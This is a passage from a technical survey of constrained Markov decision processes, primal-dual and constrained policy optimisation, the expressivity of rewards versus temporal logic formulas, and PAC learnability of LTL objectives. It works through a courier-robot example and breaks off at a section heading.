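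$$y(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $y$, so the CMDP becomes a linear program. For the courier, with one variable for each action that matters, it is

$$\begin{aligned}\max\quad & 0.99\,y_{\text{short}}+y_{\text{continue}}\\ \text{subject to}\quad & y_{\text{short}}+y_{\text{long}}=1+0.9\,y_{\text{return}}\\ & y_{\text{continue}}=0.9\,y_{\text{long}}\\ & y_{\text{return}}=0.9\,(0.99\,y_{\text{short}}+y_{\text{continue}})\\ & 0.01\,y_{\text{short}}\le 0.02\end{aligned}$$

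with all variables at least 0. The three equations balance the flow through the depot, the corridor and the customer. Visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The last line is the budget, and it permits a discounted total of two short trips. The solution has $y_{\text{short}}=2$ and $y_{\text{long}}=2.228$, so the robot takes the short route in a share $2/4.228=0.473$ of its choices.

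Two theorems of Altman's, recounted in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), justify this method. The linear program has the same optimum as the original problem, and a policy that looks only at the current state can be optimal, provided it may randomise. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves the second theorem. Any policy, however much of the history it uses, has an occupancy measure $y$. The policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y(s,a)/\sum_b y(s,b)$ has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same reward and costs.

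### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state, but the courier's CMDP does not. If the robot may use only its current state and may not randomise, its best option is the long route, with a value of 3.321, although 3.985 is possible without these restrictions.

The linear program also limits the number of states in which the policy needs to randomise. It has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints. There is one constraint per state and one per budget, and every state that the robot visits needs at least one positive variable. A CMDP with $n$ budgets therefore has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. The courier has one budget and randomises only at the depot. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies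 for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same limit for long-run average rewards and costs, assuming that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

The best policy may also depend on where the robot starts. If it began at the customer instead of the depot, its first possible fall would come one step later and count for less, so the optimal probability of taking the short route would rise from 0.473 to 0.518. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, has a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

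Some designers will not accept a random policy. The blog post on constrained MDPs mentions autonomous driving, where random choices make it harder to explain the system's behaviour and to hold anyone accountable for it. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem computationally hard. For example, the states can be cities on a map and the actions the one-way roads between them, with a reward of 1 for each departure from a home city. An upper and a lower limit can together require a value of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, where $N$ is the number of cities. A deterministic policy achieves this only if it returns home every $N$ steps after visiting every other city once. Deciding whether a map allows such a tour is NP-complete, so deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

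### The penalty behind the budget

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $F$ for each fall instead of setting a budget. The short route is then worth $4.997-0.0505F$, which equals the long route's 3.321 at $F=33.2$. The robot should always take the short route if the penalty is lower than this and the long route if it is higher. At exactly 33.2, every policy for the depot has the same value, including "always short", which breaks the budget. So no penalty makes the policy worth 3.985 uniquely optimal.

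The figure 33.2 is the budget's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best value rises as the budget grows. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.03 would add 0.332 to the best value. Putting the multiplier into the reward as a penalty gives an ordinary MDP with many optimal policies, most of which don't solve the constrained problem. The blog post uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving this ordinary MDP is enough. It concludes that the reward hypothesis, under which a single numerical signal can express any goal, appears limiting for problems with such constraints.

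The advantage for the designer is that the budget doesn't have to change with the risk. If the robot fell on 0.1% of its trips, the break-even penalty would be about 365 instead of 33.2, but a budget of 0.02 would still make sense. The short route would use only 0.0052 of that 0.02, so the robot could always take it and the multiplier would be 0. If the robot fell on 2% of its trips, the same budget would lower the probability of taking the short route to 0.255.

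Someone must still choose the budget, and 0.02 is harder to interpret than it looks. Because of discounting, a fall fifty steps after the start counts as only about 0.005, so the budget barely limits what happens after the first few dozen steps. A robot that takes the short route with probability 0.473 on every trip meets the budget, even though it falls once in about 211 trips on average and eventually falls with probability 1.

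### In expectation, with high probability, almost surely

Other policies have the same value and the same expected cost but a much lower chance of a fall.

| Policy at the depot | Value | Expected discounted cost | Probability of ever falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 3.321 | 0 | 0 |
| Short with probability 0.473 on every trip | 3.985 | 0.02 | 1 |
| One coin toss at the start: always short with probability 0.396, otherwise always long | 3.985 | 0.02 | 0.396 |
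| Short on the first two trips, short with probability 0.308 on the third, then always long | 3.985 | 0.02 | 0.023 |
| Always short | 4.997 | 0.0505 | 1 |

The policy in the fourth row randomises only once in any run. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) gives an algorithm for finding optimal policies of this kind, in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomising along a run. A policy that depends only on the current state may have to randomise infinitely often. The paper describes limited randomising as an aesthetic advantage, but for the courier it also reduces the chance of a fall from 100% to 2.3%. To follow such a policy, the robot has to count its trips.

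The three policies worth 3.985 are equally good under a limit on expected cost. A designer who cares about the differences between them needs another kind of constraint. She can limit the probability of a bad run, for example by requiring that at most 5% of robots ever fall. Only the first and fourth policies in the table meet this requirement. She can also require the limit to hold almost surely (with probability 1). If the limit is "no falls", only "always long" meets it.

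*TRC* (2023) constrains a quantity between these, the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. In the fourth policy, all of the expected cost of 0.02 comes from the 2.3% of runs with a fall. The worst 5% of runs include all of those, so the average cost over that 5% is $0.02/0.05=0.4$.

"With high probability" can also refer to the learner's knowledge, which is easy to confuse with the chance of a bad run. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that their algorithm meets its constraint in every training episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constraint is a budget for expected cost, and $\delta$ allows for the possibility that the agent's learned model of the environment is wrong. With a budget of 0.02 and $\delta=0.05$, the designer could be 95% confident that the robot's expected cost stays within 0.02, but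 not that the robot never falls.

A budget of 0 turns a limit on the expected cost into an outright ban. Costs are never negative here, so an expected cost of 0 means that the cost is 0 with probability 1. However, Wendl and colleagues assume that the best policy stays strictly below its budget, which is impossible when the budget is 0.

### Learning the multiplier

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't write down the linear program. Primal-dual methods let it learn a policy and a multiplier together. The agent improves its policy for the reward $R-\lambda C$, estimates the policy's cost, and then corrects the multiplier:

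$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises when the policy exceeds its budget and falls when the policy stays below it, so the designer does not have to guess the number 33.2.

But the courier's policy may never settle. Suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round, and $\eta=100$. Starting from $\lambda=0$, it always takes the short route. This exceeds the budget by 0.0305, so the multiplier rises by about 3.05 per round and passes 33.2 after eleven rounds. The agent then switches to the long route, which stays 0.02 below the budget, so the multiplier drops by 2 and the agent switches back. In the long run, it takes the short route in 39.6% of the rounds. The average cost over all rounds is exactly 0.02, but the agent never learns a single policy that mixes the routes. If the designer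 stops training at an arbitrary moment, she gets a robot that either exceeds the budget or leaves it unused.

A smaller $\eta$ makes the multiplier swing less but doesn't stop the policy from switching, because the best policy for any multiplier other than 33.2 is one extreme or the other. The agent has to change its policy gradually instead of jumping to the best response. The blog post argues that the policy should also change much more slowly than the multiplier, and shows this in a simulation with one state and two actions. With step sizes of $1/k$ for the policy and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the multiplier in round $k$, the policy approached the right mixture, though slowly and with oscillations. When the step sizes were swapped, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that used two step sizes had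 chosen the second arrangement. The simulation is tiny, and the post reports no known complete analysis of the version it recommends.

If no policy can meet a budget, the multiplier never stops rising, which causes a different failure. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provoked this by forbidding a video-game character to touch the ground. They replaced the impossible limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps, but by then the huge multiplier had destabilised learning and performance had collapsed. They prevented the collapse by scaling the reward and constraint weights to always sum to 1.

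### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the budget, not just the final one. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), changes a neural-network policy in small steps. In each step, the agent does the following:

1. It collects runs with its current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.
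2. From these advantages it predicts the reward and cost of nearby policies.
3. It moves to the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget and whose distance from $\pi_k$ is at most $\delta$. The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The policies within distance $\delta$ form the trust region. The algorithm needs it because the predictions assume that the new policy will visit each state as often as the old one. For example, suppose the old policy is a courier that almost always uses the long route. The predicted cost of taking the short route with probability $p$ is about $0.0369p$, so without the trust region, the budget of 0.02 would seem to allow $p=0.542$. The true cost of that policy is higher, at 0.0234, because a courier that uses the short route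 gets back to the depot sooner and faces the choice more often.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This is a bound on the violation, and it can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is $1400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound permits an excess of 140, yet a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100. They also derive an update that would keep within the budget exactly, but its steps are too small to be practical when the discount factor is close to 1.

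The program they run departs from the theorem in several further ways. It replaces the predicted reward and cost with linear approximations and the distance with a quadratic one, because the exact step takes too much computation for a network with thousands of parameters. It estimates these quantities from a finite sample of runs, then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the constraints. If an earlier error has left the policy so far over the cost limit that no allowed step would fix it, the program takes a step chosen only to lower the cost. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin to the cost, a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. The bound applies to the exact update, so an inspector can't use it to certify a policy the program produces.

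CPO differs from primal-dual learning mainly in that it computes new multipliers from scratch at every step, so they can't lag behind the policy. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The primal-dual agent roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Results on the same task were also sensitive to the size of a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1 the robot incurred massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

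*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the measure of distance so that the trust region contains only safe policies. The paper claims to guarantee that the agent satisfies its constraints throughout training, but it also says that the method reduces violations during training, which suggests that the implemented version still allows some.

### Are limits easier to set than weights?

Roy and colleagues, working partly at the game company Ubisoft, directly tested the case for budgets on video game characters. In their task, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They first tried the usual method, which subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward for each kind of bad behaviour. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward,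 and trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps.

| Requirements | Combinations of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | all met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker, lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
| Marker, lava, energy | 343 | none met all three requirements and did the task well |

Roy and colleagues then gave the same kind of agent limits instead of weights. Each cost was 1 when the unwanted behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise, so a limit was the share of steps on which the behaviour was allowed. A primal-dual method adjusted the weight, or multiplier, on each cost. With five limits, including caps on speed and on time off the ground, the agent met all the limits but failed at the task. When they added the requirement that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes, it met all the limits and did the task. It learned faster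 when they also used this requirement's multiplier to weight the main reward.

These results support the claim that searching for weights by trial and error becomes impractical as the number of requirements grows. But the comparison is uneven, because the agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps rather than 3 million and needed the extra success requirement, which the agents with fixed weights never had. The grid of seven values per weight was also coarse, so the search may have missed good combinations. The researchers chose the limits themselves and didn't test how well designers choose limits compared with weights.

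The claim that limits are easier to set than weights also applies only to some limits. Roy and colleagues concede that limits on arbitrary costs are hard to set by intuition, and mention earlier work in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the normal range of costs. Their own limits are easy to read because each is a share of time. A share of time suits lava that a character can walk out of. It suits the courier less well, because "fallen" remains true for the rest of the shift. If falls happen at random moments, a robot that falls spends on average half its shift in the stairwell, so a limit of 1% of steps would allow one robot in fifty to fall. A designer might agree to "1% of the time" without realising this.

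### A temporal logic formula as the constraint

A designer can combine the two approaches by maximising a reward while requiring a formula to hold with at least a given probability. For the courier, she might maximise early deliveries, provided that GF w ∧ G ¬x holds with probability at least 0.98. In the product MDP, she can assign a cost of 1 to entering the state "trap", which counts each fall exactly once. If she doesn't discount this cost, its expected value is the probability of falling, which equals the probability of violating the formula as long as the robot keeps delivering.

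This fixes the main weakness of the discounted budget, because a late fall now counts as much as an early one. The robot can no longer take the short route with a fixed probability on every trip, since it would eventually fall. If its choice depends only on the current product state, it must always take the long route, which is worth 3.321. It can do better by taking the short route on its first two trips, taking it on the third with probability about 0.01, and taking the long route on every later trip. That policy is worth 3.92 and satisfies the formula with probability 0.98, but it has to count trips, which the automaton doesn't do.

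Altman's theorem about policies that depend only on the current state doesn't hold here because the reward is discounted and the cost isn't. Mixing discount factors can also make a problem much harder to solve. According to the blog post, Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether many limits can all be met is NP-hard when they have different discount factors.

One solution is to give the task a fixed length. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021), which deals with signal temporal logic, and *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) both use occupancy measures for episodes of a fixed number of steps. They keep a separate variable for each state, action and time step, so the policy can change during the episode, and the problem is again a linear program. But the program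 grows with the number of steps. The courier's product has six combinations of state and action, so a shift of 10,000 steps needs 60,000 variables.

A minimum satisfaction probability also differs from the lexicographic objective of Kazemi and colleagues, which uses the reward only to choose among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. With a minimum of 0.98, the designer can accept a little risk in exchange for faster deliveries, but she may set a minimum that no policy can reach. With the faulty corridor door from the earlier example, the best possible probability is 0.8, so the constrained problem would have no solution, while the lexicographic objective would still produce a policy that reaches 0.8.

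The translation of the formula into rewards also has to be more accurate when the formula is used as a constraint. Scores that rank the policies correctly are enough for maximising the satisfaction probability, but checking a constraint requires the scores themselves to be accurate. Hahn and colleagues' sink gave "always short" a score of 0.908 at $\zeta=0.9$, so a designer who required a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9 and used this score to measure it would accept a robot that is certain to fall.

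## Choosing between rewards, logic and constraints

The courier's designer can choose between an ordinary reward, a reward machine, a formula and a budget. The choice depends on whether the requirement refers to the past, whether more of something is better or a fixed standard is enough, whether it covers every run or an average, and whether it has to work in another building. Theorems about what each formalism can express help with all four questions.

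Whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is a single deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, some reward always makes that policy optimal. The designer could give the courier a reward of 1 for choosing "long" and 0 for everything else, but she would already have to know the best policy. Skalse and Abate therefore treat a task as a ranking of all policies. A reward expresses the task if expected return ranks the policies in the same order. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank the mediocre ones correctly.

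### Requirements that refer to the past

Suppose the courier's round passes two junctions with equally long corridors to the left and right. The building's rule is to keep to one side, so the robot may go left at both junctions or right at both. An ordinary reward gives each turn a fixed contribution to the return, whatever the robot did at the other junction. The returns $V$ of the four policies therefore satisfy

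$$V_{LL}+V_{RR}=V_{LR}+V_{RL}$$

and the two permitted policies can't both score higher than the two forbidden ones.

The example is a variant of one by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward depends only on the latest transition. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm looks at every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a linear program for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and these neighbours worse. The designer must know the transition probabilities to run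 this algorithm.

Such tasks were not rare when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often a designer will run into the problem.

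Adding memory solves this problem. A reward machine can record the first turn and give a reward only if the second matches, and the formula G ¬left ∨ G ¬right also expresses the rule. A requirement that refers to the past is therefore a reason to use a reward machine or a formula, but not to give up rewards.

### Standards and degrees

A formula is either true or false of a run, which suits "never fall" better than "deliver quickly". Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms by the rankings of policies they can express. They showed that no LTL formula can strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Each policy produces a single run, which scores 0 or 1, so two of the three must tie. If three safe routes take two, three and four steps, the formula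 "delivered within three steps" separates the slowest from the others but ties the other two. An ordinary discounted reward for the delivery ranks all three.

For the same reason, LTL can't express a preference between two ways of failing. A courier that falls down the stairs and one that stands idle in the depot both violate GF w ∧ G ¬x, and both score 0, although the designer would much prefer the idle one. A formula also can't express a trade-off, such as accepting one more fall per 10,000 trips to save a minute per delivery. The designer can rank G ¬x above GF w or attach a reward, but then the ranking or reward expresses the preference, not the formula.

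Conversely, LTL can express some rankings that rewards and reward machines can't. G ¬x gives "always long" a score of 1, but it gives 0 to a courier that takes the short route with any fixed probability $p$ above 0. The discounted return of a reward or reward machine changes continuously with $p$, so if it were the same for every $p$ above 0, it would also be the same at $p=0$. Subramani and colleagues use this continuity in their proof for reward machines.

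Therefore, neither formalism includes the other. But the comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state, and it doesn't consider how hard each formalism is to optimise. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the most expressive formalisms are probably intractable in general.

### Limits, priorities and risk

Suppose the designer wants at least 98% of robots never to fall, and doesn't care about improvements beyond that. LTL can't express this, because it always ranks a satisfaction probability of 0.99 above 0.98. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally that no method that gives each run a score and averages the scores can reward reaching a threshold and ignore everything above it. The designer needs a constraint on the probability itself.

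Combining several rewards into one raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the courier serves two customers and the designer judges it by the worse-served one. Serving only the first customer gives the two customers expected returns of (10, 0), and serving only the second gives (0, 10). Choosing at random between these two policies at the start gives (5, 5), which the designer prefers. If the rewards are summed with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the mixture scores $5w_1+5w_2$. This is the average of the other two policies' scores, $10w_1$ and $10w_2$, so the mixture never scores higher than both.

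Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express ranking policies by their worst result across the rewards, counting how many thresholds a policy reaches, putting one reward strictly before another, or maximising one reward subject to a limit on another. The courier's budget for falls in the last section was such a limit, and no penalty could replace it.

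Their second theorem concerns risk. A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the payoff. If that function is the square root, the certain return is worth 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But no other reward function has a return equal to the square root of the original. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The reason is that a cautious agent's choice may depend on how much it has already earned, which a Markov reward ignores.

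"All conceivable runs" includes runs that are impossible in the given environment. Skalse and Abate concede that a suitable reward may exist if one considers only the possible runs, though finding it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and it would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the strongest case for rewards. They ask which preferences a reward can represent, and find an exact answer. The designer has preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between random mixtures of histories. A Markov reward represents these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

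- Completeness: she can compare any two options, even if she is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

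The first four axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They already guarantee a reward, the utility that each step adds, but it may depend on the entire history. With the fifth axiom, the reward need only depend on the latest transition.

Letting the discount factor differ between transitions gives the designer more freedom. For "never fall", she can set a penalty of 1 for the fall, a discount factor of 0 on that transition, and a discount factor of 1 everywhere else. The expected return over the first $n$ steps is then minus the probability that the robot falls during those steps, so the long route is better for every risk $q$ above 0. The impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes ordinary discounting.

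The conditions also explain the earlier counterexamples. Keeping to one side violates the fifth condition, because which second turn the designer prefers depends on the robot's first. Recording the first turn in the state fixes this. A limit can violate independence, and recording more history in the state doesn't fix that. Suppose the designer wants speed but allows at most 2% of robots to fall. She prefers a slow, safe route to a fast one with a 3% risk of falling. But if half the robots will take the safe route anyway, sending the other half by the fast route makes the overall risk only 1.5%, so she now prefers the fast route for that half.

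Bowling and colleagues leave open whether a designer should accept the conditions. The reversal is reasonable for a designer managing a quota for a whole fleet, but odd for one who thinks a 3% risk is unacceptable for any robot. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes a reward implicitly accepts these conditions, and so excludes goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

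A designer who rejects only the continuity axiom can rank her objectives instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterises the preferences that need a reward with two or more components, the first of which takes strict priority. It shows that optimal policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, whereas optimal policies in a CMDP do not. This favours a ranking over a budget if safety should always come first.

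Rewards also suit the standard algorithms for planning and learning, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) attributes their popularity more to this than to what they can express. But the theorem of Bowling and colleagues guarantees only that a reward exists. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing it from the designer's preferences, but this helps only if she can state those preferences consistently.

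### Moving to another environment

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give this problem as the main argument for using logic. They compare a task specification to a program that should work for every input, where the input is the environment.

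In their example, an agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action leads through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The other leads safely to the goal with probability $1-p$, but with probability $p$ the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever. The second action is right for every $p$ below 1, since the first always breaks the rule. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of $r$ for each step in a bad state, with $\gamma=0.8$. The first action incurs the penalty once, and the second incurs it $p/(1-\gamma)=5p$ times on average, after discounting. For $p=0.1$ that is 0.5 times, and any $r$ above 0.16 produces the right choice. For $p=0.3$ it is 1.5 times, so raising $r$ lowers the second action's value more than the first's, and no penalty produces the right choice.

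The formula ¬bad U goal gives the right answer for both values of $p$. But Littman and colleagues admit that the improvement comes from memory, which lets the agent's reward depend on whether it has already entered a bad state. A reward machine that ends the task at the first bad state and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal would do equally well here.

Geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL) makes the operators of linear temporal logic (LTL) expire at random, partly because an agent can't always learn to satisfy ordinary LTL from finite experience. At each step an operator expires with a small probability $\mu$, so it lasts about $1/\mu$ steps on average. "Eventually" and "until" fail if they expire before their goal is reached, while "always" succeeds if it expires before a violation. The designer combines the environment with a small MDP that tracks the formula and its expiries, and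 gives a reward of 1 for success.

Littman and colleagues demonstrated this in two grid worlds with 25 cells, where the agent had to reach a red cell without touching blue and then go to a green one. In the second grid, the agent went around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ended once it reached red. The same formula worked in both grids, but two small grids are weak evidence that the specification is independent of the environment.

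The courier example shows where that independence weakens. Take the GLTL version of ¬x U w, which asks for one delivery before any fall. The short route succeeds with probability $1-q$. The long route has one more step on which the operator can expire, so it succeeds with probability $1-\mu$. (Both figures leave out a common factor for the check at the depot.) With $\mu=0.001$, the robot takes the long route if $q=0.01$ but the short route if $q=0.0001$. Under ordinary LTL, the long route is better for every $q$ above 0. The expiry probability acts like a discount factor, and the designer again has to choose a number that suits the environment. Littman and colleagues note that their policies tend towards satisfying formulas quickly.

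Even an ordinary formula can be reused in a new environment only if its propositions can be too. For example, "fallen" needs a new detector if the next building has ramps instead of stairs. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) studies how propositions relate to a robot's interaction with its environment, and establishes when a given set of propositions is enough to express a task.

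Some requirements concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the depot". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments unless the task depends on the environment only trivially. For the courier, the designer could penalise entering the stairwell. If staff started carrying fallen robots back, that penalty would be wrong, and if the corridor door could lock the robot in, she would need another penalty. LTL doesn't help, because it describes only what happens on a run. Computation tree logic can express many modal tasks because it also describes the runs that could branch off from each state.

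### Matching requirements to formalisms

| Requirement | Courier example | Formalism | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More is better, and only the current step matters | as many early deliveries as possible | ordinary reward | the discount factor can change the best policy |
| More is better, but the past matters | payment only for parcels fetched first | reward machine | same problem with discounting |
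| Met or not met on each run | never fall, and keep delivering | LTL | no degrees, and all failures count equally |
| Met within a fixed time | no fall in the first 10,000 steps | bounded formula, or LTLf if the task ends | someone has to choose the time limit |
| Met by a margin | keep well away from the stairwell | signal temporal logic with robustness scores | only the worst moment counts |
| A limit on an average or a probability | at most 2% of robots ever fall | CMDP with an undiscounted cost | the best policy may need randomness or extra memory |
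| One aim strictly before another | avoid falls first, then save power | lexicographic objective | no gain in the second aim can justify any loss in the first |
| Caution about bad outcomes | limit the average cost of the worst 5% of runs | constraint on conditional value at risk | the best choice may depend on costs so far |
| Keeping an option open | always be able to return to the depot | computation tree logic or a modal reward | depends on which transitions are possible |

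## What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

Training has to stop at some point, and the designer then needs to know how good the policy is. Convergence in the limit doesn't tell her. A PAC guarantee does (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct"). She chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The agent observes $N$ transitions and outputs a policy $\pi$, and the guarantee is that

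$$\Pr\bigl(V^{\pi}\ge V^{*}-\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $V^\pi$ is the satisfaction probability of $\pi$ and $V^*$ is the best that any policy can achieve. The outer probability concerns the agent's luck during training. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a training run has at least a 95% chance of producing a policy within 0.1 of the best.

Yang and colleagues call a formula PAC-learnable if a single algorithm gives this guarantee in every MDP, with $N$ polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. $N$ may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. Discounted rewards meet this standard. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether a trace satisfies it. An agent can therefore learn "no fall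 in the first 10,000 steps" with a guarantee, but not "no fall ever". At about the same time, Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm gives a PAC guarantee for safety formulas.

### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses two MDPs, $M_1$ and $M_2$. In both, the agent starts in a state $g$ and can choose action $a_1$ or $a_2$. It usually stays in $g$, but with probability $p$ it leaves permanently. When it leaves in $M_1$, action $a_1$ leads to a state $h$ and $a_2$ to a state $q$. In $M_2$, the destinations are swapped. The formula is F h, which means that the agent eventually reaches $h$. An agent that always chooses the action leading to $h$ satisfies the formula with probability 1, and one that always chooses the other action never satisfies it.

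1. As long as the agent has only seen itself stay in $g$, it has no evidence about which MDP it is in.
2. Whatever policy it outputs, the satisfaction probabilities in $M_1$ and $M_2$ add up to 1, because the choices that lead to $h$ in one lead to $q$ in the other. For $\varepsilon<1/2$, the policy is therefore near-optimal in at most one of them.
3. So if the agent never sees an exit from $g$, it fails with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two MDPs.
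4. The probability of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$. The guarantee therefore requires $\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta$.

Solving for $N$ gives

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta=0.05$, this is about 230 samples if $p=0.01$, 2,300 if $p=0.001$, and 2.3 million if $p=10^{-6}$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed $N$ is enough for every MDP.

The same thing could happen to the courier if it had two equally long routes and only one of them passed a stairwell. Until the first fall, the routes would look the same. Even a one-in-a-million risk of falling would matter, because a robot that takes it on every trip eventually violates G ¬x with probability 1.

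Better exploration can't overcome the bound. It holds even if the agent can return to the start at any time and use a generative model, a simulator that lets it sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

### Every formula without a deadline

To extend the result, Yang and colleagues look for a trace that satisfies the formula, but where an event at any point could still violate it. For the courier's requirement GF w ∧ G ¬x, one such trace is ∅, {w}, ∅, {w} and so on, because a fall after any number of deliveries would violate the formula. They replace $g$ with a loop of deliveries that has two exits. One leads to further deliveries forever, and the other leads to the stairwell. An agent satisfies the formula in this MDP exactly when it takes the first exit, so the bound for F h applies.

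A trace that violates the formula works equally well if, at every step, later events could still satisfy it. For F w, this trace is ∅ forever, since a delivery at any time would satisfy the formula. Yang and colleagues prove that every formula outside the guarantee class has a satisfying trace that later events could, at every step, still turn into a violating one. They also prove that every formula outside the safety class has a violating trace that later events could, at every step, still turn into a satisfying one. Only finitary formulas belong to both classes, so every other formula has at least one of these two kinds of trace.

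They also ran existing algorithms for LTL, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, on an MDP from the proof. They varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For Bozkurt and colleagues' method, whose results they show in detail, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve for each $p$, and smaller values of $p$ needed more samples. Yang and colleagues report that the number needed for 90% success grew exponentially as $p$ fell, although the lower bound grows only in proportion to $1/p$. The other algorithms behaved similarly. A designer who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell how many samples her agent needs.

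The MDP was built to be difficult, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks are difficult in the same way. Alur and colleagues point out that existing algorithms do well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic MDPs may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

### Average rewards have the same problem

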